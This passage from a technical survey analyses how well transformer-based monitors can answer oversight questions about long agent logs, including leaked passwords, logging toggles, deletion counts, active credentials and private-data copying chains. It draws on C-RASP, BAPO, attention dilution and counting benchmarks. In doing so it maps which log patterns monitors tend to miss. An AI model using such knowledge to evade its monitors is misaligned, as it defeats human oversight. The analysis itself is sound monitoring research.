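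*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a training length from a program's size that is always sufficient. With such an algorithm, we could decide whether two programs ever disagree by running both on every string up to that length. That is impossible, because C-RASP programs can encode polynomial equations, and it has been known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have whole-number solutions. The result is about the worst program of each size, so particular tasks may still need only short examples.

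Generalization bounds exist for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, a class that cannot compute majority. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show that in this class, lengthening the training strings can help far more than adding new ones. In one task, the model reports whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. Only about one in 335,000 random 15-letter strings contains all of them, so almost no examples of that length show the model a complete set. About 90% of random 75-letter strings contain them all. In their experiments, a fixed number of training tokens often gave better results when divided into fewer, longer strings. The constants in the bounds are too large for a developer to use the bounds to decide how long a monitor's training transcripts should be.

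### Tests on strings ten times longer

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Their tasks included 17 regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading one symbol at a time. The logging question is a regular language with two states, on and off. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalized to longer strings only on the 13 languages that have programs.

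*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) extended this to 125 regular languages and strings of up to 500 symbols, again with training strings of at most 50. The network had to report the machine's state after each symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length on languages inside C-RASP, but collapsed on those outside it, usually soon after 50 symbols. Small differences in a pattern could matter a great deal. For example, results for strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" were quite different from those for strings built from "ab" and "aabb", and no earlier theory had explained why.

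The failures are stronger evidence than the successes because of how runs were selected. For each language, a search over network sizes and learning rates kept the setting that did best on the longest strings. Up to 1,000 random starts were then tried until five runs had perfect accuracy at the training length, and the main plot shows the best of these. A failure therefore means that even this search didn't find a solution that carries over to longer strings, while a success means that some run found one, though an ordinary single run might not.

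The same paper gives an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language is in C-RASP. Someone who can write a monitoring question as a finite-state machine could therefore check which group it belongs to before training a model.

### From one-task networks to large pretrained models

All these networks were small and learned a single task from scratch. Large language models first train on huge amounts of varied text, which might teach them methods that training on one task misses. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) examined this with copying and retrieval tasks. C-RASP has a program for copying a string in which every token is different, but not for copying one with repeats. It can also find the token next to the first occurrence of a given token, but not the token next to the last occurrence.

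They first prompted Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 50 tokens. The results didn't match the theory. The models copied strings with repeats almost perfectly, though no C-RASP program can do this, and did badly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, though a C-RASP program can. Pretraining had apparently given the models much more practice at some operations than others. It also left them better at copying forwards than backwards, a difference that C-RASP doesn't predict.

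The theory's predictions were more accurate on longer text. When the models copied nonsense paragraphs of about 500 tokens, almost all their mistakes began at tokens that were followed by a different token elsewhere in the paragraph, which is where the theory predicts that copying with repeats should fail. Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on each task with inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. Its accuracy stayed perfect on the six tasks that have programs and fell on the four that don't.

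C-RASP is thus a reasonable guide to what will generalize to longer transcripts when developers fine-tune a monitor on a specific question. Most monitors only follow a prompt, and C-RASP is a weaker guide for them, especially on short inputs. The evidence also comes from old models, and the fine-tuning experiment used only one of them.

Making a model larger may not help by itself. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues point to experiments from 2021 in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers, but all failed at 20 digits. Training on 30-digit numbers, however, was enough for adding 60-digit numbers. Long training inputs could therefore make the problem less pressing for current models. If a model has practised a question on million-token logs, a log of 2,000 actions is within the length it trained on. Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether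 length generalization still matters for models with very long training contexts. They didn't analyse the pretraining data, so even for the open models they tested, they couldn't say how long an input must be to exceed what the model has practised on.

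## How much of a long transcript can reach the verdict?

Even if a model was trained on million-token logs, everything its verdict depends on has to reach the vector at the final position. Attention moves this information by averaging, and it averages over more tokens as the log gets longer.

### One relevant token among many

Attention turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. Suppose that only one of $n$ tokens matters, and that its score exceeds the others, which are all equal, by $D$. Its weight is

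$$\frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}.$$

To get half the weight, the token needs a gap of $D = \ln(n-1)$. That is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.6 for 800,000, which is about the length of the overnight log if each action takes up 400 tokens. The required gap grows by only 0.7 each time the log doubles. But if training has produced a gap of only 6.9, the token's weight falls from a half at 1,000 tokens to about 0.12% at 800,000.

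*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every token's attention weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The scores always stay within such limits in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, so no fixed set of model parameters can prevent this as the transcript grows.

In a real log the competing tokens don't have equal scores, and the ones that resemble the relevant token do most of the damage. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ of the relevant one, its weight is at most

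$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If 500 harmless uploads score within 2 points of the upload that contains a password, that upload gets at most 1.5% of the weight, however low everything else scores. In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters read synthetic bank logs, each with exactly one error, and had to identify the type of error and the transaction. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the logs grew from 25 to 500 operations. Dilution probably isn't the only reason, because the models can find some of the errors, such as a payment applied twice, only by comparing two lines.

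In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured dilution directly in six safety classifiers. They placed an unsafe passage in neutral text from Wikipedia and recorded how much attention the deciding position gave it. That attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words. It did not fall when they filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe passage, so the competing text causes the loss, not the length itself. Evenly spread attention would have fallen far more than fivefold over this 128-fold increase in length, so the models do concentrate on the passage to some extent. The most attentive 5% of attention heads (the parallel averages within each layer) supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention on the passage.

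Information can survive a small weight. If one entry of the vector is 1 for the password token and exactly 0 for all others, a weight of 0.12% still leaves 0.0012 in that entry, and later layers can magnify it. But if the other tokens average even 0.002 in that entry, they contribute more to it than the password token does.

One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the length, $n$. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) shows in a simplified model that the critical rate is $\log n$. With much less scaling, all the tokens' vectors collapse towards a single direction, and with much more, attention stops moving information between tokens. Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending a model's input length, already use logarithmic scaling. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where pairs of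 cards compete for attention. Scaling tuned for tables of 8 cards failed at 48 cards and above, while scaling that grew with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

Sharper attention can't correct inaccurate scores, though. In the same paper, networks learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. When they put all their attention weight on the top-scoring item, they were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items, because training on small sets had never required them to rank items with such similar priorities.

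Logarithmic scaling also helps little when the answer requires following a chain. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), it raised one model's accuracy at retrieving an item among similar ones from 92% to 98% at 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on variable tracking, where a model follows a value through a series of assignments, rose only from 17% to 19%.

### Fractions instead of totals

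Even when attention finds every relevant token, it returns their share of the tokens, not their number. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) points out that without position or order information, a transformer produces the same result for "10" and "1100". Real models have that information, but they still have to convert a share into a total. In an average over $n = 800{,}000$ tokens, one more relevant token changes the share by only $1/n$, or 0.00000125.

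A network can avoid dividing by the full length. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction in which the final position attends only to tokens identical to its own. If there are seven of them, including itself, each gets a weight of 1/7, and the feed-forward network inverts this to get 7. The gap in scores must again grow with $\log n$ to keep the other tokens out. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer also needs a number of neurons proportional to $n$ to invert the fractions accurately enough, because large counts produce fractions that are very close together. For example, 1/199 and 1/200 differ by about 0.000025.

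The number format limits precision further. Many language models store their vectors in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It holds every whole number up to 256, but the next one it can hold is 258. If a model kept a running total in a single bfloat16 number, some neighbouring totals from 256 onwards would therefore be stored as the same value.

Fractions have the same problem. The next bfloat16 number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so if 1,001 of 2,000 actions are flagged, the share of 0.5005 rounds to exactly 0.5 and the majority is lost. The network can avoid this by storing a different quantity. If it gives each flagged action the value +1 and each cleared action −1, the average is 0.001 for 1,001 against 999 and zero for a tie. These values are easy to distinguish in bfloat16 because its numbers are much closer together near zero.

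A vector holds many numbers, so it can also split a total across several entries. One entry could count multiples of 256 and another the remainder, which is enough for exact totals up to 65,535. Or eight heads could each count over a separate stretch of 250 actions, so that no count exceeds 250. The limit of 256 therefore applies to the simplest way of storing a total, and training may or may not find a better one.

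### More kinds of item than directions

Counting several kinds of token at once uses more of the vector's dimensions. Suppose the log contains $m$ kinds of token, and each kind has its own direction at right angles to the rest. A uniform average over the log is then a histogram, and the network can read the share of any kind without interference from the others. A vector of $d$ numbers allows at most $d$ such directions, so this method requires $d \ge m$.

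With more kinds than that, some directions must overlap. If $m \ge 2d$, at least one pair of unit vectors overlaps by $1/\sqrt{2d-1}$ or more, which is 0.011 when $d$ is 4,096. If the log has 20 deletions and the other 1,980 actions are all of one kind that overlaps with deletions by this much, the reading for deletions would be off by about 22, more than the true total.

Such a log is a worst case. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) finds that nearly perpendicular directions are often good enough for counting. Counts are whole numbers, so rounding removes any error smaller than a half.

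Yehudai and colleagues prove a limit for a harder task, reporting how often the most frequent item occurs, and it applies to every one-layer transformer, not just to the histogram method. In the proof, two people each hold half of a list, and no item occurs twice within either half. The most frequent item therefore occurs twice if the halves share an item, and once otherwise. In the worst case, two people must exchange about $n$ bits to find out whether their lists of length $n$ share an item. They could find out by running the transformer together and exchanging the partial sums for its attention averages, which takes roughly $Hdp$ bits, where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the numbers per head and $p$ the bits per number. So $Hdp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$, or to $m$ if that is smaller. In the earlier example $Hdp$ was 131,072, so a log of 2,000 actions is well within this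 limit even for a single layer.

To test the role of vector length, Yehudai and colleagues trained two-layer networks with vectors of 8 to 128 numbers. The number of kinds at which accuracy fell below 80% rose roughly in line with vector length. They also asked Gemini 1.5 how often a given number appeared in a list. Errors grew as they increased the number of kinds while keeping the expected count at ten. Errors were smaller on lists of the same length with only two kinds, so list length alone doesn't explain the errors, and variety caused some of them. Google hasn't published the length of Gemini's vectors, so the test can't show whether the errors begin at the threshold the theory predicts.

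The evidence from the pretrained models in the version published in August 2026 is weaker. It covers Gemma 2 2B and three other small models, on lists of at most 30 numbers with two, four or eight kinds. These models have vectors with more than 2,000 entries, so eight kinds is far below the threshold and their mistakes must have another cause. In that version, Yehudai and colleagues also prove that to find the most frequent item, the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input must grow at least like $\sqrt{n}\, m^{1/d}$, where $n$ is the length of the list, $m$ is the number of kinds and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. With 100,000 kinds and 4,096 entries, $m^{1/d}$ is only 1.003, so at realistic sizes this bound depends on the length of the log and hardly at all on the number of kinds.

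### Different logs with nearly the same final vector

Two logs that require different answers can also end in almost the same vector, which Barbero and colleagues call representational collapse. They compare a text of $n$ tokens with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If $n$ is large, the extra copy barely changes the average in the first layer. The layer adds this average to the final token's vector, which is the same in both texts. The next layer therefore starts from nearly equal vectors, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Once the difference is too small for the number format to represent, the model must give both texts the same answer.

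In Gemma 7B, when the texts consisted only of ones, the difference between the vectors shrank almost to the limit of the number format at about 50 digits. With random digits, the difference also shrank with length, but more slowly. When the task was to copy a long string of ones, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

The monitoring case closest to the theorem's is an agent that repeats one command, such as 40 switch commands in a row compared with 41. Even then, output would normally separate the commands, and the monitor's input may end with a question or a marker instead of a repeated command. The theorem also assumes that information about position fades with distance, and the result can fail without that assumption. For example, if the attention scores alternate as 1010… for one text and 0101… for another, the resulting weights stay different at any length.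 So the theorem applies to particular pairs of texts that a model must confuse, and most pairs of long logs are not of that kind.

A token's position also affects how much of its information reaches the final vector. Barbero and colleagues bound how strongly that vector can depend on a given token by adding up the routes through which attention can carry information forward. An early token has many routes, through the positions after it, while the last token has only one. When Gemini 1.5 had to name the last digit of a run of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and it had to name the first digit. The bound is an upper limit, so having many routes doesn't guarantee that an early token's information reaches the final vector.

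### BAPO and its two bandwidths

All these bottlenecks depend on details such as number formats and vector lengths. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) leaves out such details and examines how much information must pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. For problems with a one-token answer, it models a transformer as a bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

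We cut the input after position $k$ into a prefix and a suffix. The prefix oracle $f$ reads only the prefix and sends on a summary of $a$ bits. Like the earlier positions in a decoder, it has no access to the suffix. The attention function $g$ does have access to the suffix, and decides for each prefix token separately whether to select it. The suffix oracle $h$ then receives the summary, a set $G$ of at most $b$ selected tokens with their positions, and the whole suffix. An $(a,b)$-BAPO solves a problem $p$ if

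$$h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\; G,\; x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\; k\big) = p(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

for every input and every cut. If $g$ selects more than $b$ tokens, the answer must be correct for any $b$ of them. The number $a$ is the prefix bandwidth, in bits, and $b$ is the attention bandwidth, in tokens.

A problem is BAPO-easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough to solve it at every input length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. In the table, $s$ is the number of different items that can occur, and $o(\cdot)$ means "growing more slowly than". The first five problems are easy, and the last two become hard as $s$ grows.

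| Problem | Question | Enough $(a, b)$ | Not enough $(a, b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDEX | Which item is at a given position? | $(0, 1)$ | |
| EQUALITY | Are two strings of bits identical? | $(1, 1)$ | |
| DISJOINTNESS | Do two sets have nothing in common? | $(1, 1)$ | |
| MATCH2 | Does some item cancel the last one (add up to zero in modular arithmetic)? | $(0, 1)$ | |
| Regular language with $q$ states | Does the text fit the pattern? | $(\lceil \log_2 q \rceil, 0)$ | |
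| MAJORITY | Are there more ones than zeros? | $(\lceil \log_2 n \rceil, 0)$ | $(o(\log n), o(n^{1-\epsilon}))$ for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 |
| REACHABILITY | In a network of $e$ links, does a path lead from one given point to another? | The whole prefix | $(o(e^{1/c} \log e), o(e^{1-2/c}))$ for any whole number $c \ge 3$ |
| MATCH3 | Do some two items together cancel the last one? | The whole prefix | $(o(n/b), b)$ |
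| UNIQUE | Which item occurs exactly once? | $(2s, 0)$ | $(o(s/b), b)$ |
| SETDIFF | Which item of the first list is missing from the second? | $(s, 0)$ | $(o(s/b), b)$ |

A single selected token can be enough to decide EQUALITY. Suppose the cut falls between the two strings. The attention function can compare each bit of the first string with its partner in the suffix and select any bit that differs. If there is one, the strings are different; otherwise, they are equal. Without attention, the summary would have to contain the entire first string. MATCH3 is hard because $g$ evaluates tokens one at a time, and a single token isn't enough to determine whether it belongs to a pair that cancels the last item.

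BAPO measures only how much information must cross the cut, not how hard a function is to compute or learn. Parity, for example, is hard to learn but needs only one bit because it has two states, while majority is easy to learn but BAPO-hard.

"Hard" tasks also differ greatly in how many bits their summaries take. For majority, 11 bits are enough for 2,000 items and 20 bits for a million. To find the one name that occurs exactly once among 300 possible names, the summary in the table takes 600 bits, two for each name.

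### Two beginnings with the same summary

The proofs for the hard problems all use the same idea, and majority is the simplest example. If a log of 2,000 marks is cut in the middle, the first half can contain anywhere from 0 to 1,000 flagged actions, which makes 1,001 possible totals. A nine-bit summary has only 512 possible values, so two first halves with different totals must produce the same summary.

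If these totals are 400 and 430, and a second half with 590 flagged actions is added to each, the full logs contain 990 and 1,020. Flagged actions are then in the majority only in the second log. But the suffix oracle receives the same summary and the same second half in both cases, so it must give the same answer for both logs and be wrong about one of them.

The argument so far has left out the BAPO's attention. To make attention useless, the proof adds a large block of identical entries to every first half, placed where $g$ will select them. A BAPO must work with any $b$ of the selected tokens, even if all $b$ come from that block and are therefore the same in both logs. For majority, this rules out almost any attention bandwidth that grows more slowly than the log.

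For REACHABILITY, the prefix describes a set of separate, parallel paths through many layers of links. Rearranging the links in one layer changes which starting points lead to which ends. Twenty links have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible arrangements, slightly more than a 61-bit summary can distinguish. Two arrangements must therefore share a summary, and the suffix contains a query about a start and an end that only one of them connects.

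### Where BAPO departs from a transformer

Schnabel and colleagues list several ways BAPO is more powerful than a real model. Its two oracles can do unlimited computation, although they must succeed at every cut. Its attention function can use the entire suffix at once, whereas a transformer needs several layers to pass information between suffix positions. BAPO also has exact positions, while position encodings are a source of error in real transformers.

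BAPO is weaker than a transformer in another respect, because its attention can select only the original tokens, while a transformer's later layers can also attend to intermediate results. Schnabel and colleagues argue that the suffix oracle's unlimited computation on the selected tokens makes up for this, but it does so only partly. Transformers are good at finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it, which appears to be hard for a basic BAPO. A version with several rounds of attention and graded scores can do it, but REACHABILITY, MAJORITY and MATCH3 remain hard even for that version.

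BAPO leaves out some errors, such as those caused by splitting text into tokens, so a model can still fail at a problem that is easy under BAPO. Many of the lower bounds are also loose, so the true requirements may be higher.

The biggest assumption is that the bandwidth is small and doesn't grow. The architecture doesn't require this. With an $Hdp$ of 131,072 bits per layer, a transformer has ample room for an 11-bit count, so the theorems don't prove that it must fail at majority on a log of 2,000 actions. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that trained models have a much lower "effective bandwidth", and support this with experiments on language models. They don't know the cause. Dilution and rounding are plausible, but bandwidth might also be low because passing on less exact detail helps a model to generalize.

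## Which oversight questions do the theories mark as hard?

The circuit classes, C-RASP, and BAPO disagree about which of the six questions about the overnight log are easier and which are harder. The table assumes that every action already has the label a question needs, such as "deletion" or "flagged". If a C-RASP program can answer a question, a model trained on short logs should stay correct on longer ones. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from a definition or a general theorem but that no paper states for that problem by name.

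| Question | Formal problem | AC0/TC0 | C-RASP | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Does a marked item occur? | AC0 | Program* | Easy: one selected token |
| Logging | Parity | TC0, not AC0 | No program | Easy: 1 bit* |
| Deletions | Are there at least 20 marked items? | AC0* | Program* | Easy: 5 bits* |
| Majority | Majority | TC0, not AC0 | Program | Hard: 11 bits for 2,000 actions, more for longer logs |
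| Credential | Set difference | AC0* | Program* for a fixed set of names; no known result for new names | Hard: 1 bit per name |
| Copying | Directed reachability | Outside TC0 if L ≠ NL* | Program* for a fixed set of files without overwriting; no known result for new files | Hard: may need the whole earlier log |

Only some of the matches between questions and formal problems come from published work, and none of that work is about monitors. Schnabel and colleagues matched finding the one negative review in a set of hotel reviews to INDEX, and deciding whether most of the reviews are positive to MAJORITY. They also treated following a value through a chain of variable assignments in code, a task very close to the copying question, as a case of REACHABILITY. The published work closest to the logging question is research on planning, described below. Yang and colleagues, in their work on regular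 languages, remark that an agent keeping track of its environment is simulating a finite-state machine. The matches for the deletions and credential questions are inferences from the definitions, and so is applying any of these problems to a monitor reading a log.

### Two questions without a warning

A single OR gate answers the password question, a C-RASP program checks whether the count of offending actions is at least one, and a BAPO needs to select only one such action.

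To track deletions, a finite-state machine needs 21 states, one for each count from 0 to 19 and one for "20 or more". Five bits can represent 32 states, so they are enough for a log of any length. A C-RASP program compares the count with 20. A constant-depth circuit can use one AND gate for every possible set of 20 actions and an OR gate to combine their outputs. The number of gates is polynomial because 20 is fixed, but for 2,000 actions it is about $4 \times 10^{47}$. Much smaller circuits exist, but the example shows that a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a practical circuit size at a particular length.

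Whether the deletion question is easy under BAPO also depends on the threshold staying fixed. With a threshold of 1,000, the machine has 1,001 states and the summary needs 10 bits, which still counts as easy. Majority needs 11 bits for a log of 2,000 actions, only one more, but it counts as hard because the number of bits grows with the length of the log. Schnabel and colleagues similarly note that all regular languages are BAPO-easy, but that a model with a fixed effective bandwidth may still fail on those that need many states.

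### Why parity and majority get opposite verdicts

C-RASP predicts failure on the logging question and success on majority, while BAPO predicts the reverse. Both problems are in TC0. Schnabel and colleagues note that majority should be trivial according to the circuit analysis, since one gate computes it.

The theories disagree because they limit different resources. Suppose we split the log in half after action 1,000. To decide whether most actions were flagged, we need to carry over the number flagged in the first half. To determine the state of the logging switch, we only need to carry over whether the first half had an odd number of switch commands.

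The first kind of message fits within C-RASP's communication limit. Huang and colleagues prove that for any C-RASP program, the second half of an input of length $2N$ needs at most $C \log N$ bits from the first half, where $C$ depends on the program but not on the length. That is enough for a few running totals. But the program can only add, subtract and compare these totals, so even if it passed on that the first half contains 417 switch commands, it would have no operation for determining whether 417 is odd.

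BAPO doesn't limit computation such as testing whether 417 is odd, but the message can't get longer as the log does. One bit for parity fits in the message, but a running total eventually gets too big. A TC0 circuit can pass on a total of any length and test whether it is odd.

The two predictions therefore conflict less than they seem to. C-RASP is about whether a model trained on short logs learns a rule that also works on longer ones, and BAPO is about whether enough detail reaches the answer. One model could fail at both questions, at parity because it never learned such a rule and at majority because it passes on only a rough total. A "hard" rating from either theory is a specific reason to expect trouble, but an "easy" rating only rules out one possible cause. The password and deletions questions are the only ones in the table that neither theory marks as hard.

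Both questions count as hard under AC0, so it can't settle the disagreement. Yang and colleagues show that AC0 and C-RASP each contain problems that the other lacks, so neither is a stricter version of the other. Majority has a C-RASP program but is outside AC0, while a slightly reworded version of the logging question is in AC0 but has no C-RASP program.

### Rewording the logging question

If the log has separate commands for "logging on" and "logging off", only the latest one matters. A constant-depth circuit can check in parallel whether an "off" follows each "on", so the question is in AC0. The question still requires one bit in the BAPO model, and there is still no C-RASP program for it. Using separate commands therefore makes the question easier for circuits but doesn't improve the forecast for longer logs.

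Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, studied whether a transformer can check a list of actions against explicit rules. The model must decide whether each action was allowed when it occurred and whether the actions end in the required state. This task is much like reading an agent's log, though real logs rarely come with such complete rules.

Sarrof and colleagues sort planning problems by what the actions can do:

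- If actions can only make facts true and never undo them, a C-RASP program exists. "A password has left the company" is a fact of this kind.
- If the effect of an action depends on the current state, there may be no program. They show this with Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches lights on or off, by reducing a case of it to parity. The command that switches logging works the same way.
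- If actions set a fact to true or false whatever it was before, there may again be no program, because the answer can depend on the latest action that affected the fact.
- If every action really changes each fact that it sets, a program exists.

The last condition, called well-formed, forces "on" and "off" to alternate. If logging starts on, it then ends on exactly when the two commands occur equally often, and C-RASP can compare the counts. Without the condition, counting can give the wrong answer. The log "off, off, on" has more "off" commands than "on" commands, yet logging ends up on. If the system rejected the redundant second "off" and left it out of the log, the log would be "off, on" and counting would work. The question would then be easy under all three theories, so it matters whether a log records commands or only changes of state.

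### Credentials and the number of names

Circuit complexity classes the credential question as easy. A circuit can compare each line that issues a credential with every later line that might revoke it. For 2,000 actions, that is about two million pairs. The circuit can compare them all in parallel at constant depth, so the question is in AC0.

A C-RASP program can check whether each credential is active by testing whether it was issued more often than revoked, provided that the possible names are fixed in advance and every issue or revocation changes a credential's status. But real credentials have new names, and C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols. Sarrof and colleagues extended C-RASP to C\*-RASP to handle inputs where the number of names grows with the length, and they prove that C\*-RASP can verify well-formed plans. This result should cover checking that every credential on a given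 list is inactive at the end, but it doesn't cover naming the one that is still active.

For BAPO, the question is hard when the cut falls in the middle of the revocations. Suppose the agent issued 300 credentials, revoked 150 of them before the cut and revoked 149 after it. The attention function has access to the later part, so it can select the issuing lines of the 151 credentials that aren't revoked there. But the agent had already revoked 150 of these before the cut. The attention function evaluates each earlier line separately, so it can't check an issuing line against an earlier revocation. If only a few of the selected lines get through, they may all belong to revoked credentials. The summary therefore has to record the status of each credential, which takes 300 bits.

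Narrower questions take much less memory. "Did the agent ever revoke credential X?" is a lookup, like the password question. "Is any credential still active?" requires only a count of active credentials, provided that the agent issues each one once and revokes it at most once. That count is between 0 and 300, so it fits in nine bits. Only "Which credential is still active?" requires a bit for every name.

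### Copies, overwriting and swaps

For the copying question, we can treat files as points and copies as links, and ask whether a path leads from a private file to an outside address. Unlike in ordinary reachability, the copies must also happen in the right order. This doesn't make the question easier in general, because we can turn any reachability problem into a log by writing its links as copy commands and repeating the whole list once per file. The copies along every path then appear in the right order somewhere in the log.

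*Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) lists directed reachability as complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with logarithmic memory if it may guess. Complete means an efficient method for reachability would give one for every problem in NL. L is the same class without guessing, and it contains TC0, so L and NL would be equal if TC0 contained reachability. The standard conjecture is that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

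That argument is about chains of any length, but the payroll example had only three steps: a copy, an archive and an upload. A circuit can test all 1.3 billion ways of choosing three actions in order from 2,000, so the question is in AC0 for chains of at most three steps.

The BAPO lower bound also assumes a demanding version of the question, in which the start and end of the path are named only after all the links. If a monitor knows from the beginning which files are private, it only has to track which files now contain private data. That takes one bit per file, or 300 bits for 300 files, and the published bound doesn't establish whether fewer would be enough.

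Whether a C-RASP program can track private data depends on whether files can be overwritten. With a fixed set of files and no overwriting, the set of files that contain private data can only grow. A finite-state machine that tracks this set never returns to a state it has left, and Yang and colleagues show that C-RASP has a program for every machine of this kind. But if the agent keeps overwriting one temporary file, sometimes with payroll data and sometimes with harmless data, whether an upload leaks anything depends on the latest write. This is the same problem as tracking explicit "on" and "off" commands, so no C-RASP program can solve it.

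Swapping files creates a different difficulty. Suppose an agent repeatedly swaps the names of five files, one of which holds the payroll data, and the monitor has to say whether the first file holds it at the end. Five states fit in three bits, so this is easy under BAPO. But the question belongs to a class of regular languages called non-solvable. These languages are outside TC0 if, as most theorists believe, TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and logarithmic depth. With four files the language is solvable, and a fixed number of layers is enough.

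The limit may not matter for the overnight log. Yang and colleagues also cite constructions that recognize every regular language if the number of layers grows like $\log n$. For 2,000 actions, $\log_2 n$ is about 11, and current models have dozens of layers.

### The marks that the formal problems take for granted

All these verdicts assume that every action is already marked correctly. Schnabel and colleagues made sure of this in their review tasks by checking that a language model could classify each review on its own. A real monitor has to decide for itself which commands are deletions and which strings are passwords, and its mistakes affect the six questions very differently.

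Suppose a monitor marks each of the 2,000 actions wrongly with probability $\varepsilon = 0.001$, independently of the others. It then makes two mistakes per log on average. Its answer to the logging question is right only if the number of mistakes is even, which has probability

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{2000}}{2} \approx 0.509.$$

Even if it tracked the switch perfectly, the monitor would do hardly better than a coin toss. Two mistakes rarely change a majority unless the vote is nearly tied, and they affect the deletions question only when the true count is close to 20. The monitor would do badly on the password question, although all three theories rate it as easy. In a log with no leaked password, a single wrong mark causes a false alarm, and 86% of such logs would have at least one.

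Finding an action and judging what it means are also separate skills. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested how well monitors, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, identified an agent's consequential decisions and the evidence for them. Better retrieval of evidence sometimes came with weaker interpretation of the decisions.

Marking a line sometimes requires information from other lines. In the payroll example, the upload at action 1,900 names only an archive, so the monitor must answer the copying question before it can mark that line as "sends private data".

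## How far can current models count and aggregate?

None of the three theories gives the length at which a particular model starts to fail, so researchers have to measure it. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured it for 205 models with a very simple task. The model receives a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and must reply with only the number of items. The row starts with one item and gets longer step by step, with one attempt at each length. Tools are off, so the model can't count by running a script.

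### Where exact counting stops

The first wrong answer is a poor measure of how far a model can count. In 284 of the 296 measurements (many models took the test twice, with written reasoning on and off), the model got at least one longer row right after its first mistake. Dai and Fan therefore use the whole record of $n$ tests. They cut it after the first $k$ tests, of which the model got $c_1$ right, and it got $c_2$ right after the cut. The accuracy on each side is then $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, and the log-likelihood of the record is

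$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k - c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2).$$

The counting capacity is the length up to which the model usually counts exactly. It is the length at the cut with the highest $\ell(k)$ among cuts with $p_1$ above one half and $p_2$ below it, provided that this cut fits the record clearly better than a single accuracy for all lengths.

The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test allowed for rows of up to 3,000. The median model lost count after using only 0.045% of the input length its developer advertises. Median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, while the median advertised input length rose from about 12,000 tokens to a million. (The 2023 figure comes from only four models.) Newer models from the same developer are often worse:

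| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 133 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

Accuracy falls sharply around a model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, which has a capacity of 317, was right about 80% of the time at 313 items and about 20% of the time at 345 in repeated tests. Dai and Fan retested ten models around their limits, and the drop typically spanned about a tenth of a model's capacity. Repeating the full test on the same model can change its measured capacity by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

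Most models could tell whether there were 20 deletions in the overnight log if someone first extracted them and wrote each as the same symbol. No model in the study could exactly count the 1,001 flagged actions in a close majority.

### Answers that are exactly 100 short

The wrong answers follow patterns. Many are off by a few items or by a round number such as 50 or 100. Others are round totals that the model gives for rows of many different lengths. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a capacity of 352, was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past that limit.

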